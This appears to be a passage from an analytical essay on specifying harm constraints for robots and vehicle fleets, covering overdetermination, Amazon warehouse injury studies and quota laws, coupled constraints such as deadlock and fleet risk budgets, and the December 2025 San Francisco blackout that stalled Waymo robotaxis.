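The assessment of harm also depends on which alternatives are counted. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, a car on a motorway will hit a stationary vehicle in 8 seconds. Its manufacturer assumes a driver needs 10 seconds to take over, so the car does not alert the driver, Bob, and steers into the safety fence. Bob is injured, though less badly than he would have been in the collision. If the only options were the fence and the collision, the car harmed Bob, but not "strictly", because the alternative was worse. Bob says he could have swerved to safety if the car had warned him. If he is right and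 a warning counts as an option, the car strictly harmed him. The manufacturer removed that option when it built the car, so an assessment that uses the manufacturer's list of options will favour the manufacturer.

### Three vehicles and an ambulance

Suppose three robotaxis from one fleet stop one behind another in a narrow street. An ambulance behind them cannot pass, and the delay leaves its patient with lasting damage. Any one of the robotaxis would have blocked the street by itself, so removing one would not have let the ambulance through. This is an example of overdetermination, in which an outcome has several causes and each would have been enough to produce it.

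On the counterfactual account, none of the three vehicles individually harmed the patient, because removing any one of them would have left the patient no better off, but the three together did. If a designer sets each vehicle's cost to the harm it adds given what the others are doing, each vehicle's cost is 0 and the fleet's total is also 0. Giving each vehicle a cost of 1 whenever the ambulance is stuck produces a total of 3 for one injured patient. A single cost of 1 for a blocked street gives the right total, but it depends on all three vehicles, so it is a coupled constraint.

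Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, considers a similar case in which two people shoot a third at the same time and either bullet would have been fatal. Neither shooter made a difference, yet both clearly did wrong. He argued that an act that harms nobody by itself may still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. The group responsible is the smallest one whose members would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. That group includes all three robotaxis in the street but not a fourth parked around the corner.

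The definition of a cause in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* gives the same result, since it also requires a cause to have no superfluous parts. The three stops together caused the delay, and each was part of the cause. But this result depends on how detailed the model is. The ambulance stopped behind the rearmost robotaxi and never reached the other two. In a model that includes this fact, the case is one of pre-emption, and the rearmost vehicle is the sole cause. That would be a poor basis for assigning blame, because the order in which the vehicles stopped may have been chance.

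Parfit later changed his mind. In a rough draft from 1988, *What We Together Do*, he wrote that "the mistake was mine" and that we never need to appeal to the effects of what people do together. The draft defends act consequentialism, which judges each act by its own consequences.

One way to apply that view to the robotaxis is to judge each stop by its likely effects at the time. If each of the other two vehicles has an independent 10% chance of stopping in the street, there is an 81% chance that neither does, in which case the first vehicle's stop alone makes the difference. This method works well for unconnected drivers but badly for a fleet, because if a lost network connection stops all three vehicles at once, no single stop makes the difference. The more closely the vehicles' failures are linked, the less harm the method assigns to each, although linked failures are the most likely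 to block a street.

*Overdetermination and Obligation* rejects Parfit's original view for a different reason and argues that right and wrong in these cases depend on the intentions of those who act. A stopped robotaxi has no intentions towards an ambulance, so applying this view means considering the intentions of the people who run the fleet.

The operator is also the best answer because it chose the software and the routes for all three vehicles, so a different decision would have let the ambulance through. The ordinary counterfactual account is then enough to show that the operator's decision harmed the patient. The answer is less satisfactory if the vehicles belong to three rival companies. No company could have cleared the street by itself, so the harm can be attributed only to the group, and preventing it requires a rule that binds all three.

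A cost function can also miss harm that builds up from very small effects. Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Moral Mathematics*, discusses acts whose effects are supposedly imperceptible but which together cause perceptible harm. If 300 robotaxis each slow an ambulance by one second, the patient arrives five minutes late. Each vehicle adds to the delay, but a cost function that ignores delays of less than five seconds assigns each one a cost of zero.

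### Six kinds of specification gap

A specification gap is the difference between the harms a constraint covers and the harms that occur. The table lists six kinds of gap, each with an invented example.

| Gap | Example |
|---|---|
| Omitted victim | A pavement robot has a cost for hitting pedestrians but none for forcing wheelchair users into the road. |
| Poor proxy | A factory counts emergency stops as near misses, so a robot with a broken sensor has a perfect record. |
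| Wrong threshold | A drone may fly within a metre of people, but a gust can push it two metres. |
| Averaging that hides a minority | A fleet's average waiting time is eight minutes, but one suburb waits an hour. |
| Delayed effects | A cleaning robot's fumes stay within the limit on every shift but damage workers' lungs over ten years. |
| Changed conditions | A port sets its cranes' safe swing in summer, and winter winds carry loads beyond it. |

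One limit can have several of these gaps. For example, the contact limits for robots are based on tests that excluded people with certain illnesses, which leaves out some potential victims. The limits also use force and pressure as proxies for pain.

Tightening the threshold repairs only a wrong threshold and can make other gaps worse. Suppose the pavement robot has to choose one of three routes:

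- The high street allows 10 deliveries, with 0.2 collisions with pedestrians.
- The kerb allows 9 deliveries, with 0.05 collisions, and forces 0.3 wheelchair users into the road.
- The back lane allows 8 deliveries, with 0.05 collisions and no effect on wheelchair users.

With a limit of 0.25 collisions, the robot takes the high street. If the city lowers the limit to 0.1, the robot moves to the kerb, because the back lane offers fewer deliveries and the robot's cost function leaves out harm to wheelchair users. Recorded harm falls by three-quarters, but the number of people affected rises from 0.2 to 0.35.

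**Averages and minorities.** *Quantifying Harm* compares two policies that each cause one unit of harm to each of 1,000 people in a population of 100,000. The total is the same whether the victims are a random sample or all belong to one poor community, but most people would judge the policies differently. Beckers and colleagues propose adding a penalty when a group's average harm exceeds the population's by more than a set margin. If all 1,000 victims come from a neighbourhood of 2,000 people, the average harm is 0.5 there and 0.01 overall, so the penalty would apply with a margin of 0.1. The specifier has to list the protected groups beforehand, and the penalty does not cover any group left off the list.

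**Small risks across a fleet.** The same paper describes an imaginary driverless car with a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal crash per trip at the speed limit, and half that chance at 80% of the limit. Many people would still choose the faster speed, and Beckers and colleagues suggest this is because people treat such small probabilities as zero. They suggest that a measure of harm could weight probabilities similarly, but that policymakers must consider whether it should. It should not do so for a fleet that makes a million trips a day, because the faster speed would cause about one death a day instead of one every two days, and a weight of zero would leave more than 180 extra deaths a year out of the calculation.

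A constrained Markov decision process can give a delayed harm almost no weight because of its discount factor. If each step is a day and the factor is 0.99, an injury that appears after a year counts for less than 3% of an immediate one. An injury that appears after the run has ended doesn't count at all.

An action is needlessly harmful if another would be at least as good for the person on average and cause less harm. Richens and colleagues prove that if an objective depends only on circumstances, actions and outcomes, as an ordinary cost function does, some change in how actions lead to outcomes will make a needlessly harmful action optimal, even if the system retrains after the change. The theorem applies when outcomes matter to the person and the system has at least two actions besides the default. It does not establish how likely such a change is.

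Richens and colleagues illustrate this with a model of the drug aripiprazole, fitted to clinical trial data. A rule that penalises variable results favours lower doses, which also happen to be less harmful. They then alter the model so that symptoms vary widely in untreated patients and less at higher doses. The same rule now selects a dose that does more harm and less good than the dose with the best average result.

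## Injuries from work pace in robotic warehouses

Warehouse robots can contribute to injuries without touching anyone, through a work pace that strains muscles and joints. In Amazon's robotic warehouses, low wheeled robots carry tall shelving units called pods to workers at fixed stations. A picker takes an item from the pod, puts it in a bin and turns to the next pod, which is often already waiting. In older warehouses, pickers walk along the shelves, which gives their arms and backs a rest. The robots remove most of that walking. A fleet can meet every contact limit for robots and still cause strain, because those limits don't restrict how often a worker bends, reaches and twists.

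### Fewer severe injuries, more strains

Ravindran, Burtch and Greenwood (2023), in *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, compared injuries at robotic and traditional warehouses using 2016 to 2020 records from 141 Amazon sites. They counted an injury as severe if the worker missed days of work. They estimated that robotic warehouses had 40% fewer severe injuries but 77% more non-severe ones, such as sprains and repetitive strain, which often lead to lighter duties.

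These percentages alone don't show whether robots increase injuries overall, because that also depends on how common each kind was before robots. Suppose a traditional warehouse has 4 severe and 2 non-severe injuries per 100 workers. The estimates imply 2.4 severe and 3.5 non-severe injuries with robots, so the total barely changes. If the warehouse starts with 2 severe and 4 non-severe injuries, the total rises from 6 to 8.3.

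The researchers attribute at least part of the increase in non-severe injuries to a faster pace of work. To test this, they looked at busy periods such as Black Friday and Amazon's Prime Day sale. In those periods, sprains and strains increased relative to injuries such as cuts, fractures and bruises by more at robotic sites than at traditional ones. A larger workforce would tend to increase every kind of injury, so it does not easily explain this pattern.

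George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* also reports an analysis of thousands of online posts by Amazon warehouse workers. People at robotic sites described the work as less exhausting, but some reported pick rates two to three times higher. People who post online may not be typical. Amazon did not automate warehouses at random, so other differences between the sites could explain some of the results.

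Earlier comparisons seem to contradict the fall in severe injuries. Marketplace's *Amazon automation could be making some warehouse jobs more dangerous* (2020) reports that the news organisation Reveal found serious injuries were more than 50% more common at robotic warehouses between 2016 and 2019. According to Verdict, Reveal had internal records from 150 warehouses, and the gap applies to the most common type of warehouse. OnLabor reports that the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of labour unions, found 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at Amazon's robotic sites in 2019, 54% more than at its other sites.

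Much of the conflict comes from how "serious" is defined. Senator Bernie Sanders used the coalition's figures in a 2023 letter to Amazon, reprinted in *Appendix C* of the Senate Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee. He described an injury as serious if the worker missed work or moved to modified duty. A wrist strain that puts a picker on light duty for two weeks is therefore serious in the coalition's figures but non-severe in the study by Ravindran and colleagues. In the second example above, severe injuries fall by 40%, but the total, which the coalition might count as serious, rises by 38%.

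The definition probably doesn't explain the whole difference. For the definition alone to produce a 54% gap, non-severe injuries at traditional sites would have to be about four times as common as severe ones. The coalition's figure also compares rates in one year without adjusting for other differences between the sites.

### Project Soteria

Sanders's letter opened an 18-month inquiry. The resulting report by his committee's majority staff, *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (Senate HELP Committee, 2024), describes two internal Amazon studies of work pace and injuries. The committee is strongly critical of Amazon, and its account is incomplete because it had only a few of the company's documents on the subject.

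The first study, Project Soteria, began in 2020, after injuries fell 40% below their 2019 level early in the Covid-19 pandemic. Amazon had stopped monitoring work rates, paused automatic warnings for slow workers and allowed unlimited unpaid leave. The Soteria team examined 42 possible causes, using more than 4 million data points on about 423,000 employees over 28 weeks.

The team found that injuries tended to rise with work rate. At some sites, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first warning for working too slowly. Each additional 15 hours of flexible time off cut the chance of a reported injury by an estimated 15%. The team recommended extending the pause in warnings and testing more generous leave, but Amazon's leadership asked instead for ways to reduce injuries without slowing work.

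Soteria then treated the question as a constrained optimisation problem, maximising the pick rate while limiting the likelihood of injury. It calculated that pickers could go from 282 to 341 items an hour without more injuries. This would require full staffing, over 600% more unpaid time off and many more warnings, even though the same document linked warnings to injuries. The limit was the existing injury rate, so a solution could meet it without reducing injuries.

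In a 2021 trial at an Amazon warehouse in Washington state, pickers who spent at least a quarter of their shift on another job had 50% fewer musculoskeletal disorders, which are injuries to muscles, joints, tendons and nerves. Their pick rate fell from 300 to 260 items an hour at first but ended above 300. The committee found no evidence that Amazon made the programme permanent.

Soteria also proposed a gap of 10 to 15 seconds before each new pod arrived. Amazon asked another internal team, Core AI, to check the analysis. Core AI found that faster pickers had fewer injuries and suggested that slower workers might be more prone to injury. It acknowledged that some workers might have slowed down because they were already hurt, and it had no data on the rates workers were expected to meet.

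Core AI also tried to separate the effect of pace from differences between workers by comparing unexpectedly busy days with unexpectedly quiet ones, when people worked faster or slower for reasons largely outside their control. In a report reprinted by the Senate HELP Committee, it estimated that slowing pickers by 10 items an hour would add 0.135 recordable injuries per 100 full-time workers a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.313 fewer to 0.583 more. If the effect is proportional, the interval for slowing them by 50 items an hour would run from 1.6 fewer injuries to 2.9 more. For comparison, Amazon's warehouses recorded 6.54 injuries per 100 workers in 2023.

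This result is too uncertain to show that pace is harmless. The method is also better suited to detecting injuries that happen on a busy day than strain that builds up over months. Core AI still recommended against the trial of longer gaps between pods, and Amazon dropped it. The company instead tested more frequent safety meetings for new workers.

### Project Elderwand and the limit of 1,940

In Project Elderwand, which began around 2021, Amazon's ergonomists estimated how much compression builds up in a picker's lower back and concluded that nobody should pick more than 1,940 items in a ten-hour shift. With an hour of breaks, that is about 216 items an hour. Pickers at robotic warehouses averaged 2,398 items per shift in August 2021, or about 266 an hour.

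The ergonomists estimated that the limit would reduce the risk of musculoskeletal disorders by 19.1%. But 1,940 picks is 19.1% fewer than 2,398, so the estimate assumes that risk falls in proportion to the number of picks. The Elderwand paper also states that every additional 100 items per shift raises the risk of injury by 0.7% to 0.9%. If those are relative increases, removing 458 items would reduce the risk by only 3% to 4%.

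The proposed rule used software that already showed workers 30-second stretching and breathing exercises. Those exercises had not measurably reduced these disorders. After half an hour, the new version would offer a break to anyone working faster than 216 items an hour. Fifteen minutes later, it would advise anyone still above that rate to slow down. At the end of the hour, it would impose a break long enough to bring the worker's average down to about 216. Anyone working at a pace above about 3,000 items per shift would get a compulsory break every 15 minutes.

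Amazon's researchers planned to test the limit at 25 warehouses for four months and compare injuries with those at similar sites without it. They first planned a trial at one warehouse to look for disruption to operations, though they acknowledged that this sample was too small to show whether the limit prevented injuries.

Amazon's lawyers told the committee that the company had run this smaller trial and that the software did not work effectively. An Amazon witness in a Washington state case said the software could not enforce the limit because of how it sampled people's work. Amazon then chose other ways to reduce strain, and another witness knew of no case in which the company had enforced the limit. The trial therefore suggested that the software was ineffective, but did not show whether pickers would have had fewer injuries at 1,940 items.

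### Amazon's reply

In its published reply, Amazon says that its deliveries became faster between 2019 and 2023 while injuries fell. Over those years, its US rate of recordable injuries, which require more than basic first aid, fell by 28%, and its rate of injuries that kept a worker off work for at least one day fell by 75%. Amazon attributes the faster deliveries to storing products closer to customers and removing steps from the supply chain, rather than to pushing people harder.

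These figures show that delivery can get faster without more injuries, but they do not isolate the effect of a picker's pace. The larger fall in lost-time injuries could mean that injuries became milder, or that more injured workers moved to light duty instead of staying at home.

The committee's own calculations also show a fall in recordable injuries per 100 workers:

| Year | Amazon warehouses | US warehouses with 1,000 or more workers |
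|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9.01 | 5.8 |
| 2020 | 6.59 | 5.5 |
| 2021 | 7.64 | 6.7 |
| 2022 | 6.97 | 6.8 |
| 2023 | 6.54 | 5.4 |

The size of the fall depends heavily on the starting year. According to the committee, Amazon's injury rate in 2019 was 24% higher than in 2017, which puts the 2017 rate at about 7.3. Measured from 2017, the fall is only about 10%. Amazon told Fortune (2024) that it has consistently used 2019 as its benchmark.

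Amazon and the committee also disagree about which warehouses to compare. Amazon compares itself with warehouses that have at least 1,000 workers, because the buildings in its comparison have 1,400 on average. The committee prefers the average for all warehouses, which was 4.8 recordable injuries per 100 workers in 2023, because only 40% of Amazon's warehouses have 1,000 workers or more. Amazon also accounts for 79% of employment in American warehouses of that size, according to NELP's *The Injury Crisis in U.S. Warehouses* (2024), so its benchmark consists largely of its own warehouses. Amazon adds that its courier and delivery operations had 6.3 recordable injuries per 100 workers in 2023, compared with an average of 9.7 for that industry.

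Amazon says it never used Soteria's analysis and that its economists found the analysis flawed. One of them testified that the analysis lacked data on individual workers and did not account for every other factor that might explain the results. The objection is reasonable because the pandemic changed many things at once. Amazon also says the Elderwand trial showed that forced breaks were ineffective. It describes its performance expectations as achievable because they reflect what each site's workers already accomplish, adjusted for factors such as the season. However, a pace that most workers can achieve in the short term may still injure some of them over several years.

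The strongest independent support for Amazon comes from a case in Washington state, where regulators had cited the company for hazardous work. After six weeks of testimony, a judge vacated the citations and ruled that the state had not proved Amazon's pace of work was hazardous, which is not a finding that the pace is safe. An appeal board upheld the decision, and the state indicated that it would appeal again.

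Amazon also dismisses the committee's interviews with 135 workers as unverified anecdotes from a workforce of more than 800,000. It denies using its first-aid centres to hide injuries, and says that a federal investigation of its records found only small clerical errors. But even accurate injury logs can miss workers who rest at home without seeking treatment. *Half of Amazon’s warehouse workers are injured after just 3 years* (Day, 2023) describes a survey in which more than two-thirds of Amazon warehouse workers had taken unpaid time off to recover from pain or exhaustion.

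Amazon's alternatives to a limit on picks include adjustable workstations and software that stores items between mid-thigh and shoulder height. Amazon says the software reduced cumulative forces on the lower back by an average of 5%. A National Safety Council case study reports that a later version reduced cumulative lower-back compression by a further 0.6% per pick. If strain is proportional to compression, a 5% reduction would raise the safe number of picks from 1,940 to about 2,040. For 2,398 picks to be safe by Elderwand's standard, each pick would have to strain the back 19% less.

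### The limit as a constraint on the fleet

Amazon could apply Elderwand's limit to the program that assigns pods to stations, instead of interrupting workers who go too fast. Let $x_{ri}$ be the number of items that picker $i$ takes during a shift from pods delivered by robot $r$. The program would then solve

$$\max \sum_i\sum_r x_{ri} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_r x_{ri} \le 1940 \ \text{ for every picker } i$$

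The limit on a picker's workload is a coupled constraint because the workload depends on all the robots that serve the station. If 20 robots each bring a picker 100 items, the picker handles 2,000 and exceeds the limit, even though each robot brings only a twentieth of the items.

The limit also has to apply to each person. If it applied only to the warehouse's average, one picker could handle 3,000 items while another handled 880. A maximum for each shift would let someone work very fast for several hours and then stop, so Elderwand's software checked the rate every hour.

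Suppose a warehouse has 100 pickers who each handle 2,398 items a shift. The table shows three ways to meet the limit.

| Arrangement | Items per worker | Items per shift |
|---|---|---|
| No limit, 100 pickers | 2,398 | 239,800 |
| Limit, 100 pickers | 1,940 | 194,000 |
| Limit, 124 pickers | 1,934 | 239,800 |
| 134 workers take turns at 100 picking stations and 34 other jobs | 1,790 | 239,800 |

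With the same staff, the limit reduces output by 19%. The loss could be larger if pickers work at different speeds. For example, if half handle 1,800 items and half handle 2,996, the limit slows only the faster group, and total output falls by 22% unless the slower group can pick more.

Hiring 24 more pickers would restore the original output if the warehouse has enough stations. If each picker costs $300 a shift, this would add $7,200 a shift, or 3 cents per item. The warehouse would save about $19 a shift if every picker could handle one more item, and this saving is the shadow price of the limit.

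Rotation could be much cheaper. If the 34 other jobs already exist and everyone can do both kinds of work equally well, the warehouse needs no extra staff and nobody has to pick more slowly. The benefit depends on the other jobs, since someone who moves from picking to loading pods may keep straining the same muscles. Counting picks would not reveal this, because the count is only a proxy for strain and ignores item weight and shelf height.

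### Quota laws and ergonomic enforcement

No federal rule in the United States limits how many items a warehouse worker may pick. The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued a general ergonomics standard in 2000, but Congress repealed it in 2001. OSHA therefore has to rely on employers' general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised serious hazards, and show at each site that the pace of work is such a hazard.

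OSHA has cited Amazon for ergonomic hazards at several warehouses and recommended fewer repetitions and more breaks. The penalties are small. The Senate HELP Committee says the maximum is just over $16,000 for each serious violation, and calculates that OSHA proposed less than $300,000 in total for more than 50 Amazon violations over two years. The warehouse in the example above would spend more than $300,000 on additional pickers in 42 shifts.

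In December 2024, shortly after the committee published its report, Amazon and OSHA settled ergonomic cases at ten sites. Amazon agreed to pay $145,000 and to apply ergonomic measures across its US warehouses. The settlement did not impose Elderwand's limit or any other maximum number of picks.

States have regulated work pace mainly through warehouse quota laws, which California, New York, Minnesota, Washington and Oregon passed between 2021 and 2024. California's law, in force since January 2022, requires large employers to give workers a written description of any quota that applies to them. The law also bans quotas that prevent workers from taking meal and rest breaks, using the toilet or following safety laws. In 2024 the state fined Amazon $5.9 million for failing to provide written quotas at two warehouses. Amazon appealed and denied having fixed quotas.

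These laws let the employer set the quota. A warehouse could tell its pickers in writing that it expects 266 items an hour, allow every required break and still exceed Elderwand's limit. To show that the quota itself was unlawful, a regulator would probably have to prove that the pace violated a safety law, which Washington state failed to do.

Some states also use injury rates to decide which warehouses to investigate. California's labour commissioner must consider an investigation when a warehouse's rate is at least 50% above the industry average. Minnesota requires an investigation when the rate is at least 30% above average. A warehouse with Amazon's 2023 rate of 6.54 would be 36% above the national average of 4.8, enough to trigger an investigation in Minnesota but not a review in California.

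A New York law that took effect in June 2025 goes further. It requires large warehouse employers to have ergonomic experts evaluate jobs for the risk of musculoskeletal injury, including from a rapid pace, and to correct the hazards they find. This could lead a warehouse to adopt a limit like Elderwand's, but the law does not set a number of picks.

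## Limits on each machine and limits on the whole fleet

A picker's workload depends on every robot that serves the station, so limits on individual robots cannot control it. Similarly, the vehicles in a fleet can each stay within their own limits and still block a street together.

### Deadlock

Suppose four warehouse robots reach a crossing at the same moment, one from each direction. The crossing is a square of four cells, and each robot drives into the first cell on its path. To go straight on, each robot now needs the cell in front of it, which another robot occupies. All four obey the rule "do not enter an occupied cell", so none can move, and the robots are in deadlock. A cost function that counts collisions stays at zero during the deadlock, even though the robots deliver nothing. A run-time filter would not help, because standing still breaks no rule.

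Computer scientists have studied deadlock since programs first had to share memory and printers. Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani (1971), in *System Deadlocks*, set out four conditions that must all hold for one to occur. At the crossing they are:

- Only one robot can use a cell at a time.
- A robot keeps its cell while it waits for the next one.
- Nothing can force a robot to give up its cell.
- The robots form a circle in which each waits for the one ahead.

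Removing any one condition prevents the deadlock. The collision limit creates the condition that robots can't share a cell, so designers work on the others. A robot could reserve both cells it needs before it enters, or reverse when its way is blocked. A controller could also admit at most three robots at a time. That leaves one cell free, so some robot can always move as long as the exits are clear. The limit of three is a coupled constraint, because whether a robot may enter depends on where the others are.

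### When one agent's choice restricts another's

Alatur and colleagues study coupled constraints in constrained Markov potential games. In such a game, all agents share a single function called the potential. When one agent changes its policy and the others keep theirs, the potential changes by exactly as much as that agent's expected reward. The simplest case is a team whose members all receive the same reward.

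A potential makes it easy to show that an equilibrium exists, because the joint policy with the highest potential among those that meet the limit is one. If an agent could gain by changing its policy without breaking the limit, the new joint policy would also meet the limit and have a higher potential, which is impossible. Alatur and colleagues turn this argument into a learning method in which one agent at a time improves its policy within the limit while the others keep theirs fixed. The potential rises at every step, so the process ends close to an equilibrium. The method has to start from a joint policy that already meets the limit.

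The equilibrium it reaches may not be the best one, for example when two robots share a limit of 0.1 collisions per run and robot B gains more from working fast than robot A does.

| Robot A | Robot B | Deliveries | Average collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Slow | 12 | 0 |
| Fast | Slow | 16 | 0.1 |
| Slow | Fast | 19 | 0.1 |
| Fast | Fast | 23 | 0.3 |

If A is already working fast, B cannot speed up without breaking the limit, and slowing A alone would only reduce deliveries. The robots stay at 16 deliveries, although they could make 19 with the same number of collisions if A slowed down and B sped up at the same time.

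An agent can also have no permitted action. Suppose two robots draw power from a circuit with a limit of 10 kilowatts, and each needs at least 3 to hold up its load. If one draws 8, the other must either overload the circuit or drop its load. Debreu's 1952 theorem on games of this kind guarantees an equilibrium only if, among other conditions, every player has a permitted choice whatever the others do. That condition does not hold on roads, where a robotaxi with a stopped car in front and a fire engine behind may be unable to let the fire engine past without hitting something.

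### Dividing a risk budget

An operator can stop one machine from using up the fleet's whole risk allowance by dividing it among the machines in advance. Suppose a fleet of 100 robots must keep the chance of injuring anyone in a given month to 1%. The operator could allow each robot 0.01%. The chance that at least one robot injures somebody is never greater than the sum of the individual chances, so the fleet meets its limit if every robot meets its own. If the robots fail independently, the fleet's chance is 0.995%, which is almost the whole allowance. If they only ever fail together, it is 0.01%, and the limit on each robot is a hundred times stricter than necessary.

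The robots' shares of the allowed risk need not be equal. The fleet delivers most when a small increase in any robot's share would add the same number of deliveries, which means giving larger shares to the robots that can make the most deliveries with them. The people who work beside those robots then bear more of the danger.

This kind of division does not work when the harm depends on how many machines fail at once. A city can probably deal with a few stalled robotaxis, but not a hundred. Suppose each car in a fleet of 100 has a 1% chance of stalling in a given hour, and the chance of more than five stalling in that hour must be kept to 0.1%. The table compares independent faults with faults that stop every car, such as a network failure.

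| | Independent faults | Half from a common cause | All from a common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given car stalls | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Average number stalled | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that at least one stalls | 63% | 40% | 1% |
| Chance that more than five stall | 0.05% | 0.5% | 1% |

Every car meets a limit of 1% in all three columns, but the fleet meets its own limit only when the faults are independent. An operator who counts the hours with at least one stall would wrongly conclude that linked faults make the fleet safer, because that count falls as the faults become more closely linked. Making each car more reliable would not be enough, because in the middle column, removing every independent fault would still leave a 0.5% chance that the whole fleet stops.

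### The San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025

In December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there, according to Fortune. Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. When a car's software cannot determine whether to cross, it may send a request to remote assistance, a team of people who answer such requests but do not drive the cars. The car waits for their reply.

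Waymo (2026) gave this timeline to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | The first traffic signals fail, but the cars cross them without notable trouble. |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts to recall some cars because its own facilities have lost power. |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests rise well above their usual level, and replies slow down. |
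| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends the service and hurries to park or recall its cars. |
| Next day | Service resumes, except in areas still without power. |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside help. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and crews had to retrieve it after the rest.

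Some later accounts give a figure of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which appears to be a count of stops rather than cars. The figure also includes stops in ordinary congestion, so it overstates the effect of the dark signals, but it treats a two-minute stop the same as a two-hour one. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's representatives declined to say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA).

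Waymo at first refused to give the commission even the number of stops, saying it was a trade secret, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It released the figure three weeks later.

SFCTA reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one at the substation where the blackout began. The city's emergency staff called Waymo's first-responder hotline 31 times, according to The Voice of San Francisco. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold.

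Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually called Waymo's chief executive and asked the company to take its cars off the road immediately. Lurie said the company complied, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

#### Waymo's explanation and changes

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published three days after the blackout, attributes the delays to a "concentrated spike" in confirmation requests. The company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Waymo had introduced the requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked well enough in smaller outages.

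At the hearing, Waymo's managers also explained why they had not suspended the service sooner. Their protocol was to take passengers to their destinations, so they did not cancel trips already under way. The Voice of San Francisco reports that the utility's estimates of when power would return had also been too optimistic.

Waymo added an internal alert that warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out, and cars there no longer need to consult remote assistance at dark signals, according to Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. Waymo also said it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but its managers would not say how many people it had added. They also would not commit to connecting the city's "avoid the area" notices to the cars' software, a step the fire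 and emergency departments had recommended.

When another power cut hit San Francisco's traffic signals on 18 July 2026, Waymo voluntarily paused part of its service, according to World Journal's *Waymo國慶日堵塞交通 掀新一輪無人車監管討論*. Pausing service should prevent a repeat of December's jams, but it does not show whether the cars could now keep driving through a large blackout.

#### Koopman's and Smith's criticisms

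Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies automated vehicle safety, called the episode an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. He thinks Waymo lacked the capacity to help so many cars at once and should have suspended the service as soon as the cars had trouble. Fortune reports that he worries most about an earthquake, when robotaxis could block roads that rescuers need.

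*On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, by the law professor Bryant Walker Smith, considers three possible causes. The cars might have lost their wireless connection, they might have rejected all the advice from remote staff, or Waymo might have mismanaged the queue of requests. Several experts initially suspected the wireless network. Waymo's account points instead to the number of requests, though it doesn't settle whether better management of the queue would have helped.

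Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. To clear such a jam, staff have to free certain cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. If five cars are waiting in a line and the front car sent its request last, staff who answer requests in the order they arrive will start with the four cars behind it, which cannot move until the front car does.

### How requests overwhelm remote staff

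A backlog of requests can develop suddenly. Suppose 800 robotaxis share 20 remote assistants, and each request takes half a minute to answer, so together the assistants can answer 40 a minute. On a normal day, each car sends about one request per hour of driving, or about 13 a minute across the fleet, and the assistants answer at once.

In a blackout, the cars meet dark signals and send requests more often. Let $N$ be the number of cars, $T$ the driving time between one car's requests, $W$ the time it then spends stopped, and $c$ the number of requests that staff can answer per minute. A car sends one request every $T+W$ minutes. Once staff are fully occupied, the fleet's requests must match what they can answer, so

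$$\frac{N}{T+W} = c \quad\Rightarrow\quad W = \frac{N}{c} - T$$

With 800 cars and 40 answers a minute, $N/c$ is 20 minutes. The table gives long-run averages and ignores random bunching.

| Driving time between requests | Time stopped per request | Cars stopped at any moment |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 0.5 minutes | 7 |
| 24 minutes | 0.5 minutes | 16 |
| 12 minutes | 8 minutes | 320 |
| 6 minutes | 14 minutes | 560 |

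When requests double from one every 24 minutes to one every 12, the number of stopped cars rises twentyfold. About 290 cars would stop within half an hour, so an operator who takes an hour to react would be too late to prevent most of the stoppages. If congestion makes the streets so confusing that each answer takes 45 seconds instead of 30, the number of stopped cars rises from 320 to 480.

No car in this example breaks a rule. Each waits for confirmation, as its software requires, but the same 20 people answer all the cars' requests. The cars therefore share a limit of 40 requests a minute, a coupled constraint that no single car's software takes into account. The operator could clear the backlog by doubling the staff or by letting the cars skip half of their requests. Waymo's new treatment of blacked-out regions reduces requests, so it depends on the cars correctly interpreting the signals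 for which they no longer request confirmation.

The ratio of staff to cars in the example is realistic. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 about 70 remote agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one agent for every 43 vehicles. The other values are made up, so the example is not an estimate of how many cars were waiting in San Francisco.

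### Does stopping in a lane count as safe?

When an automated car cannot continue a trip, it should reach a minimal risk condition, which is roughly a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. The term comes from J3016, the standard in which the engineering body SAE International defines levels of driving automation. A level 4 system must be able to reach this state without human help, while a level 3 system may rely on a person to take over.

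Smith has argued for four years that the definition needs a minimum standard. If a car keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it waits for remote assistance, he would call it level 4. If it just pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not, he thinks level 3 is arguably the better label. Level 3 would be a problem for a robotaxi, which may have nobody on board to take over.

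Stopping in a lane can prevent a crash but still delay an ambulance. A stationary car cannot run anyone over, and a car that is unsure whether a junction is clear may be safer staying where it is than hurrying to the kerb. Waymo could also point out that most of the cars in December later drove on, so they paused their trips rather than failing to complete them. But a ten-minute pause in the middle of a junction obstructs an ambulance as much as a breakdown does, and the definition does not account for that delay because it covers only crashes.

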